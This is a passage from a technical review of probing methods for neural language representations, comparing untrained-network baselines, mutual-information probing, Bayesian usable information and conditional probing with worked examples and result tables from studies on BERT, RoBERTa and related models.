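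The effect also may not extend beyond language. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) compares pretrained and random versions of networks that process recordings of brain activity. On sleep staging, random weights matched or beat pretraining for three of the six models. Cutting the labels to 10% did not reveal a hidden benefit of pretraining. The pretrained network gained more than 0.02 relative to the random one in only 5 of 18 comparisons, and in three of those five it was still not ahead.

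### Networks that are only partly untrained

Researchers call a baseline "untrained" whether they randomise the whole network or keep trained word vectors and randomise only the weights above them. Zhang and Bowman randomised everything. Voita and Titov randomised only the weights above ELMo's word vectors, and found that description length separates trained from random ELMo much more clearly than accuracy does. Hewitt and Liang also ran an untrained recurrent network over ELMo's trained word vectors, and Wieting and Kiela built their random encoders on trained word vectors.

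Keeping the trained word vectors isolates what training added to the layers above them. It also makes the baseline much stronger, since those vectors can hold much of what the whole network learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows this with Pythia-160M, a small language model, and a probe that predicts the latitude and longitude of named places. From the trained word vectors alone, the probe explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. After the vectors passed through randomised layers, it explained about 38%. The trained layers did only somewhat better than the random ones. Most of what a linear probe could read was already in the word vectors, so this result doesn't show that training taught the model little about geography.

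The untrained encoder should also match the trained one in reading direction and number of dimensions. In Zhang and Bowman's study, a trained language model that read only from left to right scored 84.9% on supertagging, below the 85.4% of an untrained encoder that read in both directions. That gap reflects access to the following words more than the effect of training. When Wieting and Kiela averaged trained word vectors of 300 dimensions, a classifier identified the words in a sentence with 87.5% accuracy. With a random projection to 4,096 dimensions, accuracy rose to 97.1%, although the projection added no information.

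An untrained network's results also depend on which random weights it draws. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, two draws of the same network differed by 0.030 on average and by as much as 0.115. Zhang and Bowman's two draws differed by only 0.1 points on tagging with all the data, so chance is unlikely to explain their result, but confirming a smaller gain would require more draws.

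*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this comparison into a statistical test by comparing BERT with 100 randomised copies. If *k* of the copies match or beat the trained network, the *p*-value is (1 + *k*)/101. When the task was to judge whether film reviews were positive, every layer of BERT did better than guessing, but none differed significantly from the random copies. For part-of-speech tagging, only the middle layers differed significantly. The tagging test used 500 sentences, about as many as Zhang and Bowman's smallest training set, so a small sample does not guarantee a clear difference at every layer.

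### Testing on words the probe has not seen

If probes on untrained encoders succeed by memorising, removing the memorisable examples from the test should reveal the difference training made. *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets* (Ray Choudhury and Kalra, 2023) tests this on 17 datasets. Edge probing gives a probe the vectors for one or two stretches of text and asks for a label, such as the type of a named entity or the role of a phrase in an event. Ray Choudhury and Kalra removed test items that a probe could label by recalling an identical training item, then compared BERT and RoBERTa with randomised versions.

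On the Penn Treebank tags, a probe with one hidden layer scored 84.3% on trained BERT and 48.8% on random BERT after the filtering. The drops Ray Choudhury and Kalra report imply scores of about 97% and 83% before filtering, so the gap grew from about 14 points to more than 35. On the filtered data for the roles of phrases, the same kind of probe scored 80.3% on trained BERT and 51.1% on random BERT. For one set of named entities, the scores were 84.6% and 38.5%. Ray Choudhury and Kalra conclude that biased datasets largely explain why random encoders had seemed so good, and that ordinary probes are adequate once those biases are removed.

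However, the tagging result covers a very small part of the text. The paper describes the removed items as those that appear in the training data with only one label, and says they make up 97.1% of the total. That cannot be right for part-of-speech tags, since the lookup table tags only 89.9% of words correctly. The figure is much closer to the share of test words that occur in the training data at all. The remaining 2.9% are therefore probably words the probe has never seen, for which a random encoder provides little information beyond the neighbouring words and any familiar word fragments.

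This is still good evidence about training the network. A probe that tags unfamiliar words correctly must be relying on similarities the network learned between words, because those words were not in the probe's own training data. But the test does not show how much training the network contributes to the other 97%, including ambiguous words such as "blind", where context matters most.

Filtering also did not produce a clear difference on every task. When the task was to decide whether two words in the Penn Treebank were grammatically linked, a linear probe scored 64.5% on trained BERT and 63.1% on random BERT, while a probe with a hidden layer scored 86.7% and 80.1%. The linear probe's near-tie probably reflects its own weakness, because the probes were given the average of the two words' vectors, and a linear probe cannot compare two vectors once they are averaged. On a small set of difficult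 pronouns, the linear probe was at chance on both trained and random BERT.

### Whether the gain is linguistic structure

Even a clear gain over random weights does not show what the network learned. Kunz and Kuhlmann propose a rival explanation, the context-only hypothesis, that a probe uses only the identities of the neighbouring words. They trained probes to predict those words from a single BERT vector, with a vocabulary of 8,282. Accuracy at the best layers was 62.3% for the next word, 51.2% for the previous one and 24.2% for words two places away. With BERT's context-free vectors, accuracy for neighbouring words was only 6% to 12%.

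An untrained encoder also carries context, but Kunz and Kuhlmann argue that comparing against it does not control for context, because the trained and untrained vectors can differ in more than syntax. Training may have compressed the context better or selected more useful parts of it, and either could raise the probe's accuracy without the network having represented any grammatical structure.

The objection is correct about what the subtraction can establish, but the strict form of the hypothesis fits poorly with Zhang and Bowman's results. Their LSTMs' trained states were worse than untrained ones for identifying neighbouring words, yet the trained language models' states were better for part-of-speech tagging. Kunz and Kuhlmann did not test an untrained BERT or ELMo, so they do not show whether the same holds for those models. They do allow that a vector might preserve a similar word instead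 of the exact one, which would often be just as useful. For example, a state could record that a modal verb came before "blind" without recording whether it was "can" or "may". But a network that groups neighbouring words in this way has already learned something about parts of speech.

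## Mutual information: the argument for using the most accurate probe

Control tasks and untrained encoders are both ways to correct for what a probe learns from its labels. Pimentel and colleagues argue that no correction is needed, and that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex. But the same argument led them to doubt whether probing can reveal anything about a network.

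### From a probe's errors to a bound on information

They want to measure the mutual information, I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R). Counting tags in a treebank gives a reasonable estimate of H(T), but H(T | R) depends on p(t | r), the true probability of each tag given each vector, which nobody knows. A probe approximates this probability with q(t | r).

For any vector *r* and its correct tag *t*,

−log₂ p(t | r) = −log₂ q(t | r) − log₂ [p(t | r) / q(t | r)],

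because the two *q* terms cancel. Averaging over all the words in the language turns the left side into H(T | R). The first term on the right becomes the probe's cross-entropy, and the second subtracts the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

H(T | R) = cross-entropy − divergence.

The divergence is never negative, so

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − cross-entropy.

Suppose the tags have an entropy of 3.6 bits. A linear probe with a cross-entropy of 0.5 bits gives a lower bound of 3.1 bits on the information the vectors hold about the tag, and a deep probe with a cross-entropy of 0.3 bits gives a lower bound of 3.3 bits. Apart from sampling error, neither bound can exceed the true value, so the probe with the lower cross-entropy gives the better estimate, however many layers it has.

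Strictly speaking, the best probe is the one with the lowest cross-entropy, which is not always the most accurate one. One probe might tag 95% of words correctly, giving the correct tag a probability of 0.99 when it is right and 0.001 when it is wrong. Another might tag 94% correctly, with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.03. The first has a cross-entropy of 0.51 bits and the second 0.37 bits, so the less accurate probe gives the tighter bound, because it assigns the correct tag more probability when it is wrong.

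The bound also holds only for text the probe has not seen. A large probe can memorise every tag in its training text and bring its cross-entropy there close to zero, whatever the vectors contain. Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 probes for each estimate, with randomly chosen depth, width and dropout. They kept the one with the lowest cross-entropy on development data and reported its cross-entropy on the test data.

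### Why learning the task does not count against a probe

Pimentel and colleagues call Hewitt and Liang's question a false dichotomy because, on their definition, encoding the property and learning the task always come together. A probe learns the task by bringing q(t | r) closer to p(t | r), which describes how vectors and tags occur together. If the vectors had no connection with the tags, no amount of training would bring the cross-entropy on new text below H(T), because a probe cannot add information to the vectors of words it has not seen.

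A probe tagged about 90% of words correctly from Zhang and Bowman's random word vectors. Hewitt and Liang would attribute most of that accuracy to what the probe learned. On the mutual-information view, the vectors hold most of the information about the tags because they identify the words, and the probe only learned how to use it. This view therefore defines "encodes" so that it does not matter whether the probe had to learn the link between vector and tag.

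### Control functions and gain

Pimentel and colleagues still want a baseline, but they remove information from the representation instead of randomising the labels. They do this with a control function c, which takes a vector and returns something simpler. The one they use most maps BERT's vector for "love" in any sentence to the word type "love", then looks up a fixed vector for that word.

By the data-processing inequality, I(T; R) ≥ I(T; c(R)), since anything one can predict from c(R), one can also predict from R by applying c first. The gain is the amount of information that the control function removes:

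gain = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)) = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R).

It equals a conditional mutual information, which is the information that R adds for someone who already knows c(R). By definition,

I(T; R | c(R)) = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R, c(R)).

Since c(R) is a function of R, knowing both leaves the same uncertainty about T as knowing R alone, so H(T | R, c(R)) = H(T | R). Substituting this gives the gain.

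Gains in part-of-speech tagging are bound to be small. If "blind" is an adjective half the time and a verb the other half, knowing the word leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about its tag, and a vector that determines the tag has a gain of 1 bit. For "office", which is always a noun, the gain is zero. In a text where one word in ten is like "blind" and the rest are like "office", the average gain is 0.1 bits.

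To estimate the gain, researchers train one probe on R and another on c(R) and subtract the cross-entropies. But each probe has its own divergence, so

true gain = estimated gain + divergence of the probe on R − divergence of the probe on c(R).

The estimated gain can therefore be too high or too low. This weakens the case for the best probe, because each estimate of mutual information is guaranteed not to be too high, but the difference between two estimates is not. The estimated gain rises if only the probe on BERT improves and falls if only the probe on the word vectors does. Zhu and Rudzicz found that selectivity, measured in cross-entropy, has a very similar error.

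### What a perfect probe would measure

The data-processing inequality also applies to BERT itself, which computes its vectors from the sentence S. Pimentel and colleagues assume that every occurrence of a word, in every sentence and position, has a vector that no other occurrence shares. Someone with unlimited time could then work back from the vectors to the sentence. Working back is also a function, so it cannot add information either:

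I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S)) ≥ I(T; S).

Both can hold only if the quantities are equal, so BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about the tags as the plain sentence does.

With perfect probes, the gain over the word type becomes I(T; S | W), the information about T that the sentence S adds to the word W. This quantity is a property of the language, such as English or Turkish, so it would be the same for BERT, ELMo and an untrained encoder whose vectors were also unique. The large differences that Zhang and Bowman found between trained and untrained encoders would disappear. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that, under their own definition, looking for syntax in contextual vectors is "nonsensical", because the answer is known in advance.

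They support the uniqueness assumption by noting that there are countably many sentences but uncountably many possible vectors, so two sentences are extremely unlikely to share one. This makes the assumption plausible but doesn't prove it, since a network could systematically discard a distinction between sentences. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved for a different kind of network, transformers that read from left to right, that different texts almost surely get different vectors at the last word, both before and after training. They also ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no two texts with the same vector.

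Their theorem does not cover BERT, which reads in both directions. Rounding the numbers in a network can also create collisions. In a left-to-right model, a word's vector reflects only the text up to that word. The vector for "love" in "love is blind" is the same whatever follows, so it cannot encode the whole sentence.

### Results in eleven languages

Pimentel and colleagues tested their method on multilingual BERT, a single network trained on text in many languages. For the control function they used fastText, which gives each word one vector regardless of context. The vectors are trained on large amounts of text in the language concerned and use the letter sequences inside each word. The table gives the results in bits, ordered by the estimated gain for part-of-speech tags. Rounding explains small discrepancies.

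| Language | Training words | Tag entropy | Uncertainty left with BERT | Left with fastText | Gain, tags | Gain, dependency labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 295,899 | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| English | 203,762 | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Marathi | 2,997 | 3.17 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Urdu | 108,674 | 3.23 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Czech | 1,173,281 | 3.33 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
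| Telugu | 5,082 | 2.73 | 0.42 | 0.42 | −0.00 | 0.23 |
| Indonesian | 97,495 | 3.24 | 0.38 | 0.35 | −0.03 | 0.36 |
| Basque | 72,869 | 3.17 | 0.36 | 0.29 | −0.06 | 0.13 |
| Finnish | 162,584 | 3.17 | 0.25 | 0.19 | −0.06 | 0.10 |
| Tamil | 6,329 | 3.15 | 0.58 | 0.47 | −0.11 | 0.06 |
| Turkish | 37,769 | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 | 0.05 |

In English, the best probe on fastText leaves 0.39 of the tag's 3.61 bits of entropy unexplained, so fastText's vectors hold at least 3.22 bits of information about the tag. BERT's hold at least 3.38 bits, so the estimated gain is 0.16 bits.

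Pimentel and colleagues report this as 4.4% of the tag entropy and conclude that BERT adds little. The percentage looks small partly because they divide by all 3.61 bits, and the word alone accounts for most of those. BERT removes 41% of the 0.39 bits that fastText leaves. They also conclude, more safely, that words are not very ambiguous in their part of speech, so tagging is a poor test of what context adds.

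The true gain for Turkish cannot be negative, because BERT's vector identifies the word, and the word determines its fastText vector. The measured gain of −0.13 bits must therefore be due to the probes. The formula for the true gain shows that the BERT probe's divergence exceeds the fastText probe's by at least 0.13 bits, which means the BERT probe used the information in its input less effectively. It was also less accurate (92%, against 95% with fastText).

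Scarce training data cannot be the whole explanation. Finnish has a negative gain despite having over 160,000 training words, while Marathi has a positive gain with fewer than 3,000, although its test set has only 412 words. Word endings are a likely factor, since they reveal much about the part of speech in languages such as Turkish and Finnish, and fastText makes them easy to use.

The Turkish case also shows that the best-probe rule, taken literally, has strange results. A probe for BERT's Turkish vectors could recover the word from the vector, look up that word's fastText vector and pass it to the fastText probe. This would leave 0.23 bits of uncertainty instead of 0.36, so it would be the better probe by Pimentel and colleagues' criterion, even though almost everything it used would come from fastText. A still better probe could reconstruct the sentence and run a good tagger on it.

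Comparing two control functions reveals the same weakness. Besides fastText, Pimentel and colleagues used one-hot vectors, which only identify the word. If fastText gives every word a different vector, both controls hold the same information in theory. In the experiment, one-hot vectors left 0.64 bits of uncertainty in English and 0.88 in Turkish, compared with 0.39 and 0.23 for fastText. Measured against one-hot vectors, BERT's gain is positive in all eleven languages and reaches 0.99 bits in Tamil. The difference between the two controls therefore comes from how easily a probe can learn from each. For example, a one-hot vector gives a probe no useful information about a word that was absent from the probe's training data.

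BERT does better on dependency labels, which name the relation between a word and its head. The probe receives the vectors of both words. Context matters more for this task, since "love" is the subject in "love is blind" but the object in "greed can blind love". BERT's estimated gain over fastText is positive in every language, from 0.05 bits in Turkish to 0.55 in English. The gain is at most about 12% of the label entropy. But in English, the remaining uncertainty falls from 1.00 bits with fastText to 0.45 with BERT, and accuracy rises from 78% to 91%.

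### Encrypted documents

Hewitt and colleagues accept the data-processing argument but draw the opposite conclusion from it. If half the documents in a collection are about politics and half about sport, the plain text of each document determines its topic and so holds 1 bit of information about it. An encrypted copy also holds 1 bit, provided that someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. The two versions therefore have the same mutual information with the topic, although any practical classifier would do well on the plain text and no better than guessing on the encrypted copy.

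The example draws on *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020), which used RSA encryption to argue that processing can create usable information. Decrypting a message doesn't increase its mutual information with the topic, but it makes the topic far easier to predict. Hewitt and colleagues see BERT's computation in the same way, as making properties easier to read. They point out that giving every sentence its own number would preserve as much mutual information as BERT does. Pimentel and colleagues had concluded that probing might not make sense, but Hewitt and colleagues conclude that "estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing".

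This objection doesn't refute the mathematics, but it shows that mutual information is the wrong quantity to measure for most purposes. The eleven-language experiment supports the objection, since fastText and one-hot vectors gave such different results. In another example, Nikolaou and colleagues prove that the vector at the last word identifies the entire text, but their algorithm for recovering the text needs the vectors at every position. They leave an efficient method that uses only the last vector to future work.

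Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, apply similar reasoning to the data used to train AI systems. One of their theorems, about generators that stretch a short random seed into a long string, shows that how much information the string contains depends on the observer's computing power. The string has only as much entropy as the seed for an observer with unlimited computing power, but nearly every bit is unpredictable to an observer limited to polynomial time.

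### Bayesian mutual information

Pimentel and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection. Their 2020 paper acknowledges that BERT may make syntax easier to extract, and it ends by urging researchers to study ease of extraction instead of probe size or total information. But the paper offers no way to measure ease of extraction. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) proposed a measure in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*.

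Mutual information assumes that one knows the true probabilities. Pimentel and Cotterell instead ask how much a learner gains from the representation after seeing only N labelled examples, which they write as d_N:

I_θ(R → T | d_N) = H_θ(T | d_N) − H_θ(T | R, d_N).

Both terms on the right are cross-entropies, so they measure how well the learner's beliefs predict real data. One is for a learner that predicts each tag from the tag frequencies in the N examples, and the other is for a learner that also uses the vector. The difference is the Bayesian mutual information. With no examples it is zero, since the learner has not yet learned how the vector relates to the tag. It can be negative if learning from a few examples makes predictions with the vector worse than predictions without it.

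Under this measure, processing can add information. Their proof uses a case that can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose the chance of an alarm depends on how far a daily count lies above its long-run average, and equals 1/(1 + e^−(count − average)). The average is 10 and today's count is 12, so the chance is 88%. A learner knows the formula but thinks the average is equally likely to be 8 or 12. From the count alone, it predicts 74%, the mean of 98% and 50%. If someone subtracts the true average from the count and gives the learner the result, 2, it predicts 88%.

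Subtracting 10 is reversible, so it doesn't change the ordinary mutual information. It still helps the learner, because whoever did the subtraction knew the average and the learner didn't. BERT can help a probe in the same way. It learned regularities from a great deal of text and applies them when it computes a vector. A probe trained on a thousand labelled words couldn't learn those regularities from its own data.

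The advantage shrinks with more data. If the family of probes includes the true relation between vectors and tags, the Bayesian mutual information approaches the ordinary mutual information as N grows, and all representations with unique vectors end up with the same value. If it doesn't, the limit is the usable information for that family. Pimentel and Cotterell therefore looked at how fast the information rises. They trained probes in English, Basque, Marathi and Turkish on 50 amounts of data, from a single example to a whole treebank.

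In part-of-speech tagging, the probe needed much more data to extract information from random word vectors than from fastText, but in English the random vectors came close to fastText with enough data, as the theory predicts. English tags were easier to extract from ALBERT, a smaller variant of BERT, than from BERT or RoBERTa. In the other three languages, multilingual BERT did about as well as fastText. In English dependency labelling with very little data, the probe easily overfit the large vectors of BERT and its variants, so they gave negative information, while fastText already gave positive information.

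This improves on the 2020 argument because it can distinguish representations that contain the same information. But the result is a curve over amounts of training data, and the ranking can change along it. In English dependency labelling, BERT and its relatives start below fastText, but the 2020 experiment, which used the whole treebank, put BERT well ahead. The theory doesn't specify how much data to use, a gap Kunz and Kuhlmann also ran into with small training sets. The experiment is also less Bayesian than its name suggests. Averaging over every possible probe was not feasible, so Pimentel and Cotterell trained a single probe at each step with a penalty on large weights. In practice, they ran a much finer version of Zhang and Bowman's comparison of 1%, 10% and 100% of the labels.

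### When the best probe is still the right choice

The rule is good advice about how thoroughly to train a probe. A researcher who asks what a linear probe can extract needs the best linear probe, because a badly trained one would understate the answer. Following the rule also helps prevent hasty negative results, since a more powerful probe may find information that a simple one missed. But even a very powerful probe cannot prove that information is missing, because its estimate is only a lower bound.

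The advice to ignore a probe's complexity no longer holds when the question is about the network, and Pimentel himself has helped to show why. He is the last author of *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025), which examines causal abstraction, a method that many researchers had hoped would avoid the problems of probing. In causal abstraction, researchers replace part of a network's internal state with a state from another input and check whether the output changes as a proposed algorithm predicts. They first need a map that locates the algorithm's variables in the network. The paper proves that, if the map can be arbitrarily complex and different inputs have different internal states, one can match almost any network to any algorithm.

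They then found such maps in practice. Their test sentences introduced two people and stopped before naming the one who receives something, as in "Kristi gave it to". With a flexible map, they perfectly matched an algorithm for this task to language models with random weights, which could not do the task at all. The proof guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that one can learn it from limited data. The experiment shows that learning one can be easy enough to mislead.

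Some of the argument's original proponents have since accepted that a probe needs limits. One proposal was to plot accuracy against complexity for many probes. In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) concede that probing "only makes sense with some constraint on probe complexity" and base that constraint on the network's own architecture. A transformer combines information from different words through components called attention heads, so they built a probe with the same form as an attention head and trained it to predict each sentence's dependency tree.

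This design still uses an unrestricted probe to estimate the total information available. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues used a deep network to estimate that an English sentence holds 31.2 bits of information about its tree. The attention-shaped probe extracted up to 28.0 of those bits, or 90%, from BERT and much less from an untrained network. Since 31.2 is a lower bound, the true share may be smaller. When they replaced the trained probe with BERT's own attention heads, none produced a close match to a dependency tree. An attention head could therefore read most of the syntax in BERT's vectors, but the experiment doesn't establish whether BERT's own heads do.

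## Conditional probing: measuring what a representation adds to a baseline

Pimentel and colleagues estimated what context adds by subtracting the results of two separate probes. Hewitt and colleagues base their objection to this subtraction on a hypothetical representation that encodes a word's part of speech only when it is not the word's most common one.

Hewitt's essay *Conditional Probing and Usable Information* works through a four-word example in which "record" is both a noun and a verb, as in "they record the record". A context-free vector is the same for both occurrences, so a probe on it gives both the more common tag. If that tag is noun, the probe gets three words right, or 75%. A hypothetical representation is all zeros for those three words and identifies only the verb, so a probe on it scores 25%, not counting lucky guesses. Its baselined score is 25 − 75 = −50 points, which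 researchers would normally report as a negative result.

A probe that receives both vectors gets all four words right, so the representation adds 25 points to the accuracy of the word vector alone. The subtraction had lowered the representation's score because it lacked three tags that the word vector already supplied.

### The procedure and what it estimates

The experimenter trains two probes from the same family. The first receives the baseline vector concatenated with the representation, [B; R], and the second receives [B; 0], with zeros in place of the representation. The experimenter then tests both on new text and subtracts the second score from the first. The zeros only keep the two inputs the same length, so any other constant would work, as would training the second probe on B alone.

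To say what this difference measures, Hewitt and colleagues use the theory of usable information, or V-information, from Xu and colleagues. V stands for a predictive family, the set of functions that an observer may use to turn an input into probabilities for each label. The V-entropy is the cross-entropy of the best function in that set:

H_V(T | R) = inf over *f* in V of the average of −log₂ *f*[r](t).

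Here "inf" means the lowest value that the family can reach or approach. Usable information is the reduction in V-entropy that comes from seeing the representation, and conditional usable information is the same reduction for an observer who already has the baseline:

I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

I_V(R → T | B) = H_V(T | B) − H_V(T | B, R).

If V contains every function, these formulas give ordinary mutual information. If T is a number and V contains only linear predictions with normally distributed errors of fixed variance, usable information is the variance of T multiplied by the share of it that the predictions explain (R²). The direction of the arrow in the notation matters because predicting T from R can be easier than predicting R from T. Restricting the family also makes usable information easier to estimate. Xu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the estimation error that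 is smaller for simpler families and typically shrinks with the inverse square root of the number of examples.

V must satisfy one condition, which Xu and colleagues call optional ignorance: an observer who receives an extra input must be able to ignore it. A linear probe can do so by setting the weights on that input to zero. This condition guarantees that conditional usable information is never negative. Take any function *f* that a probe could use on [b; 0]. By optional ignorance, V also contains a function that returns *f*(b, 0) whatever r is. That function is available to a probe that receives [b; r], so the best probe on both vectors must do at least as well as the best probe on the baseline:

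H_V(T | B, R) ≤ H_V(T | B).

Hewitt and colleagues give networks whose first layer has frozen random weights as an example of a family that fails the condition. The frozen layer mixes b and r, so the trainable layers above it cannot simply drop r.

Xu and colleagues represented a missing input with a special null symbol. With several inputs, their approach would need separate conditions for every combination of missing inputs. Hewitt and colleagues replaced the symbol with an arbitrary constant, so the experimenter can use zeros.

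### When subtraction and conditioning agree

The baselined score estimates H_V(T | B) − H_V(T | R). Subtracting it from the conditional score leaves

H_V(T | R) − H_V(T | B, R),

which is the usable information that the baseline adds to the representation. In the four-word example, measured in accuracy, it is 100 − 25 = 75 points, the distance from −50 to +25.

When the baseline B is a function of the representation R, as in Pimentel and colleagues' gain, this difference disappears for unlimited probes because they can compute B from R. But a limited probe may be unable to do so.

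*Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* (Liang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. (This Liang is not Hewitt's co-author.) A number O is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1. The answer to a yes-or-no question is "yes" with a probability of 73% if O is −1 or 1, and 50% if O is 0. A logistic probe's predicted probability can only rise or only fall as its input grows. Since −1 and 1 have the same effect on the answer, the best logistic probe on O ignores it. A logistic probe on O² predicts as well as possible and removes about 0.037 bits of uncertainty.

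Suppose the representation is O and the baseline is O², which is a function of O. With unlimited probes, conditioning and subtraction both give zero. With logistic probes, conditioning still gives zero because the baseline already supplies everything useful, but subtraction gives −0.037 bits.

Liang and colleagues reverse the case, with O as the baseline and O² as the representation. The conditional score is then +0.037 bits, even though O fully determines O². They use this result to warn that an improved probe does not prove that the added vector holds new information. Their warning is correct about mutual information, but Hewitt and colleagues would accept the 0.037 bits as a real contribution because the probe could not compute the square itself.

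### Part of speech in the deeper layers of RoBERTa

Hewitt and Liang left open whether part of speech is harder to read from a network's deeper layers only because the word's identity is harder to read there. Conditioning on the word's identity can answer this. Hewitt and colleagues tested this method on ELMo and on RoBERTa-base, which has a context-independent embedding layer and twelve layers above it.

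They used linear probes and English text to predict five properties: part of speech with 17 coarse tags, part of speech with finer English tags, the grammatical relation between a word and its head, named entities, and whether a sentence's sentiment is positive or negative. For sentiment, they averaged the word vectors before applying the probe. The baseline was always the embedding layer. The table shows how many bits of usable information each of three of the twelve layers adds to that baseline, calculated from the V-entropies they report.

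| Property | Subtraction: layer 4 | Layer 7 | Layer 12 | Conditioning: layer 4 | Layer 7 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 17 tags | 0.219 | 0.210 | 0.175 | 0.226 | 0.226 | 0.219 |
| Part of speech, English tags | 0.212 | 0.199 | 0.162 | 0.219 | 0.218 | 0.213 |
| Relation labels | 0.841 | 0.828 | 0.722 | 0.873 | 0.857 | 0.784 |
| Named entities | 0.224 | 0.221 | 0.200 | 0.227 | 0.225 | 0.206 |
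| Sentiment | 0.098 | 0.181 | 0.060 | 0.090 | 0.188 | 0.076 |

Between layers 4 and 12, RoBERTa loses a fifth of its information about the 17 coarse tags when measured by subtraction, but only 3% when measured by conditioning. A linear probe can therefore read the information that was missing from the embeddings almost as easily in the last layer as in layer 4. Most of the information that becomes harder to read was already in the embeddings.

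Conditioning also reduces the decline for relation labels, but by a smaller amount. It barely changes the trends for named entities and sentiment. Sentiment information peaks at layer 7 and then falls sharply by either measure.

The part-of-speech effect is small in absolute terms. At layer 12, a probe on RoBERTa's vectors alone tags 96.9% of words correctly, and adding the embeddings raises this to 97.5%. But the two methods differ by 0.044 bits on the coarse tags at that layer, which is well above the apparent noise. When Hewitt and colleagues gave a probe the embeddings twice, which adds no information, the estimated uncertainty changed by 0.001 bits for the coarse tags and 0.004 bits for sentiment.

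For sentiment at layer 4, conditioning gives a lower score than subtraction, which cannot happen with the true quantities. Adding the embeddings raised the estimated uncertainty from 0.545 to 0.549 bits, even though the best linear probe could have ignored them.

### The answer depends on the probe family

On this view, a representation encodes a property if adding the representation to a stated baseline helps a stated family of probes predict the property. Hewitt and colleagues treat the family as a hypothesis about the form in which the network holds the property, and they deliberately do not say which family is correct. A low score with linear probes is evidence against the hypothesis that weighted sums are enough to read the property, but the network may still hold the property in another form.

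Garg applied conditional probing to Othello-GPT, a network trained on sequences of moves in the board game Othello, where a player's discs change colour when the opponent encloses them. The baseline recorded which player had placed each disc but not the changes of colour. Linear probes given only this baseline predicted whether each square was black, white or empty with 76.8% accuracy. Adding the network's internal state gave 76.7%, so by this measure the internal state added nothing to the baseline.

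Garg then labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. Accuracy rose from 80.8% with the baseline alone to 98.9% with the internal state added. Converting between these labels and the original colour labels requires swapping the colours depending on whose turn it is, which a linear probe cannot do. The first result therefore shows that the linear hypothesis failed for the colour labels, but it is little evidence about whether the network tracks the board. With the colour labels, a nonlinear probe on the internal state reached 89%, compared with 80% for the best classifier on the baseline features.

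### The answer depends on the baseline

A stronger baseline leaves less for the representation to add. In *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams*, Sun and Kazakov (2026) studied the language model Qwen3-32B acting as a customer-service agent. The agent calls software tools, for example to look up a customer and then the customer's order, and some calls use the results of earlier ones. A linear probe had to predict, from the model's internal states at two calls, whether the later call used a result of the earlier one.

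They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a linked pair of calls above an unlinked pair. A baseline using only five numbers that describe the positions of the calls scored 0.792, and adding the internal states raised this to 0.869, a gain of 0.078. When the baseline also included the names of the tools, it scored 0.823 alone, and the states added only 0.041. Both gains are correct, but each measures what the states add to a different baseline, so a reader who sees only one cannot tell how much of it a slightly better baseline would remove.

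The uncertainty that a baseline leaves also limits the score. In the RoBERTa study, layer 4 adds almost four times as many bits about relation labels as about coarse part-of-speech tags, but the embeddings leave 1.47 bits of uncertainty about relation labels and only 0.34 about the tags. Layer 4 removes about 60% of that uncertainty for relation labels and 67% for tags, so it adds proportionally more about the tags.

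This can mislead researchers who compare datasets. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of simulated studies that all estimate the same effect. He probed them for the logarithm of the studies' total precision, which depends on each study's reported sampling variance and on hidden differences between the studies. The baseline contained only the reported variances. When Garg moved to data dominated by sampling noise, the conditional gain in R² fell from 0.58 to 0.31, which could be misread as the representation becoming much worse.

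But the new data also contained less information about the hidden differences. A linear probe given features of the full input could improve on the baseline by 0.62 on the original data and by only 0.33 on the new data. The transformer's states provided about 95% of the available gain in both cases. Garg therefore recommends dividing the conditional score by the available gain. That works well in a simulation, where the best possible prediction can be calculated, but nobody knows the best possible prediction for most questions about language.

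### Separating context from training

Conditioning on word embeddings gives both probes the word's identity, so both can memorise its usual tag. Subtracting one probe's performance from the other's cancels the effect of that memorisation. The subtraction does not cancel what a probe learns from combinations of words, so an untrained encoder, which also carries context, can add usable information beyond the word's identity.

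Hewitt and colleagues did not test an untrained RoBERTa, so their results do not show how much of the 0.219 bits at layer 12 comes from training. The share that an untrained network would also provide may be small for language, but it was nearly the whole amount in the molecule-designing network that A S and colleagues probed.

Sun and Kazakov included a random version of Qwen3-32B. Adding its states to the position baseline lowered AUROC by 0.053, while adding the trained model's states raised it by 0.078. They attribute the whole gap of 0.131 to training. But the drop must come from poor fitting, since a probe that ignored the random states would have matched the baseline. The probe had only 1,129 pairs of calls to learn from, each described by 10,240 numbers. Counting the random model's contribution as zero would leave a gap of 0.078.

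Another option is to use the untrained encoder itself as the baseline. If U is the vector that an untrained encoder of the same design computes for a word, the score would be

I_V(R → T | U) = H_V(T | U) − H_V(T | U, R).

The score would measure the information that the trained encoder makes usable to the chosen probes beyond what the untrained encoder already makes usable. This is an inference from the definitions, not an experimental result. Zhang and Bowman instead train separate probes on R and U and subtract the scores. Subtraction gives their trained encoders a negative score for identifying neighbouring words, but conditioning would not penalise those encoders for the detail they had discarded.

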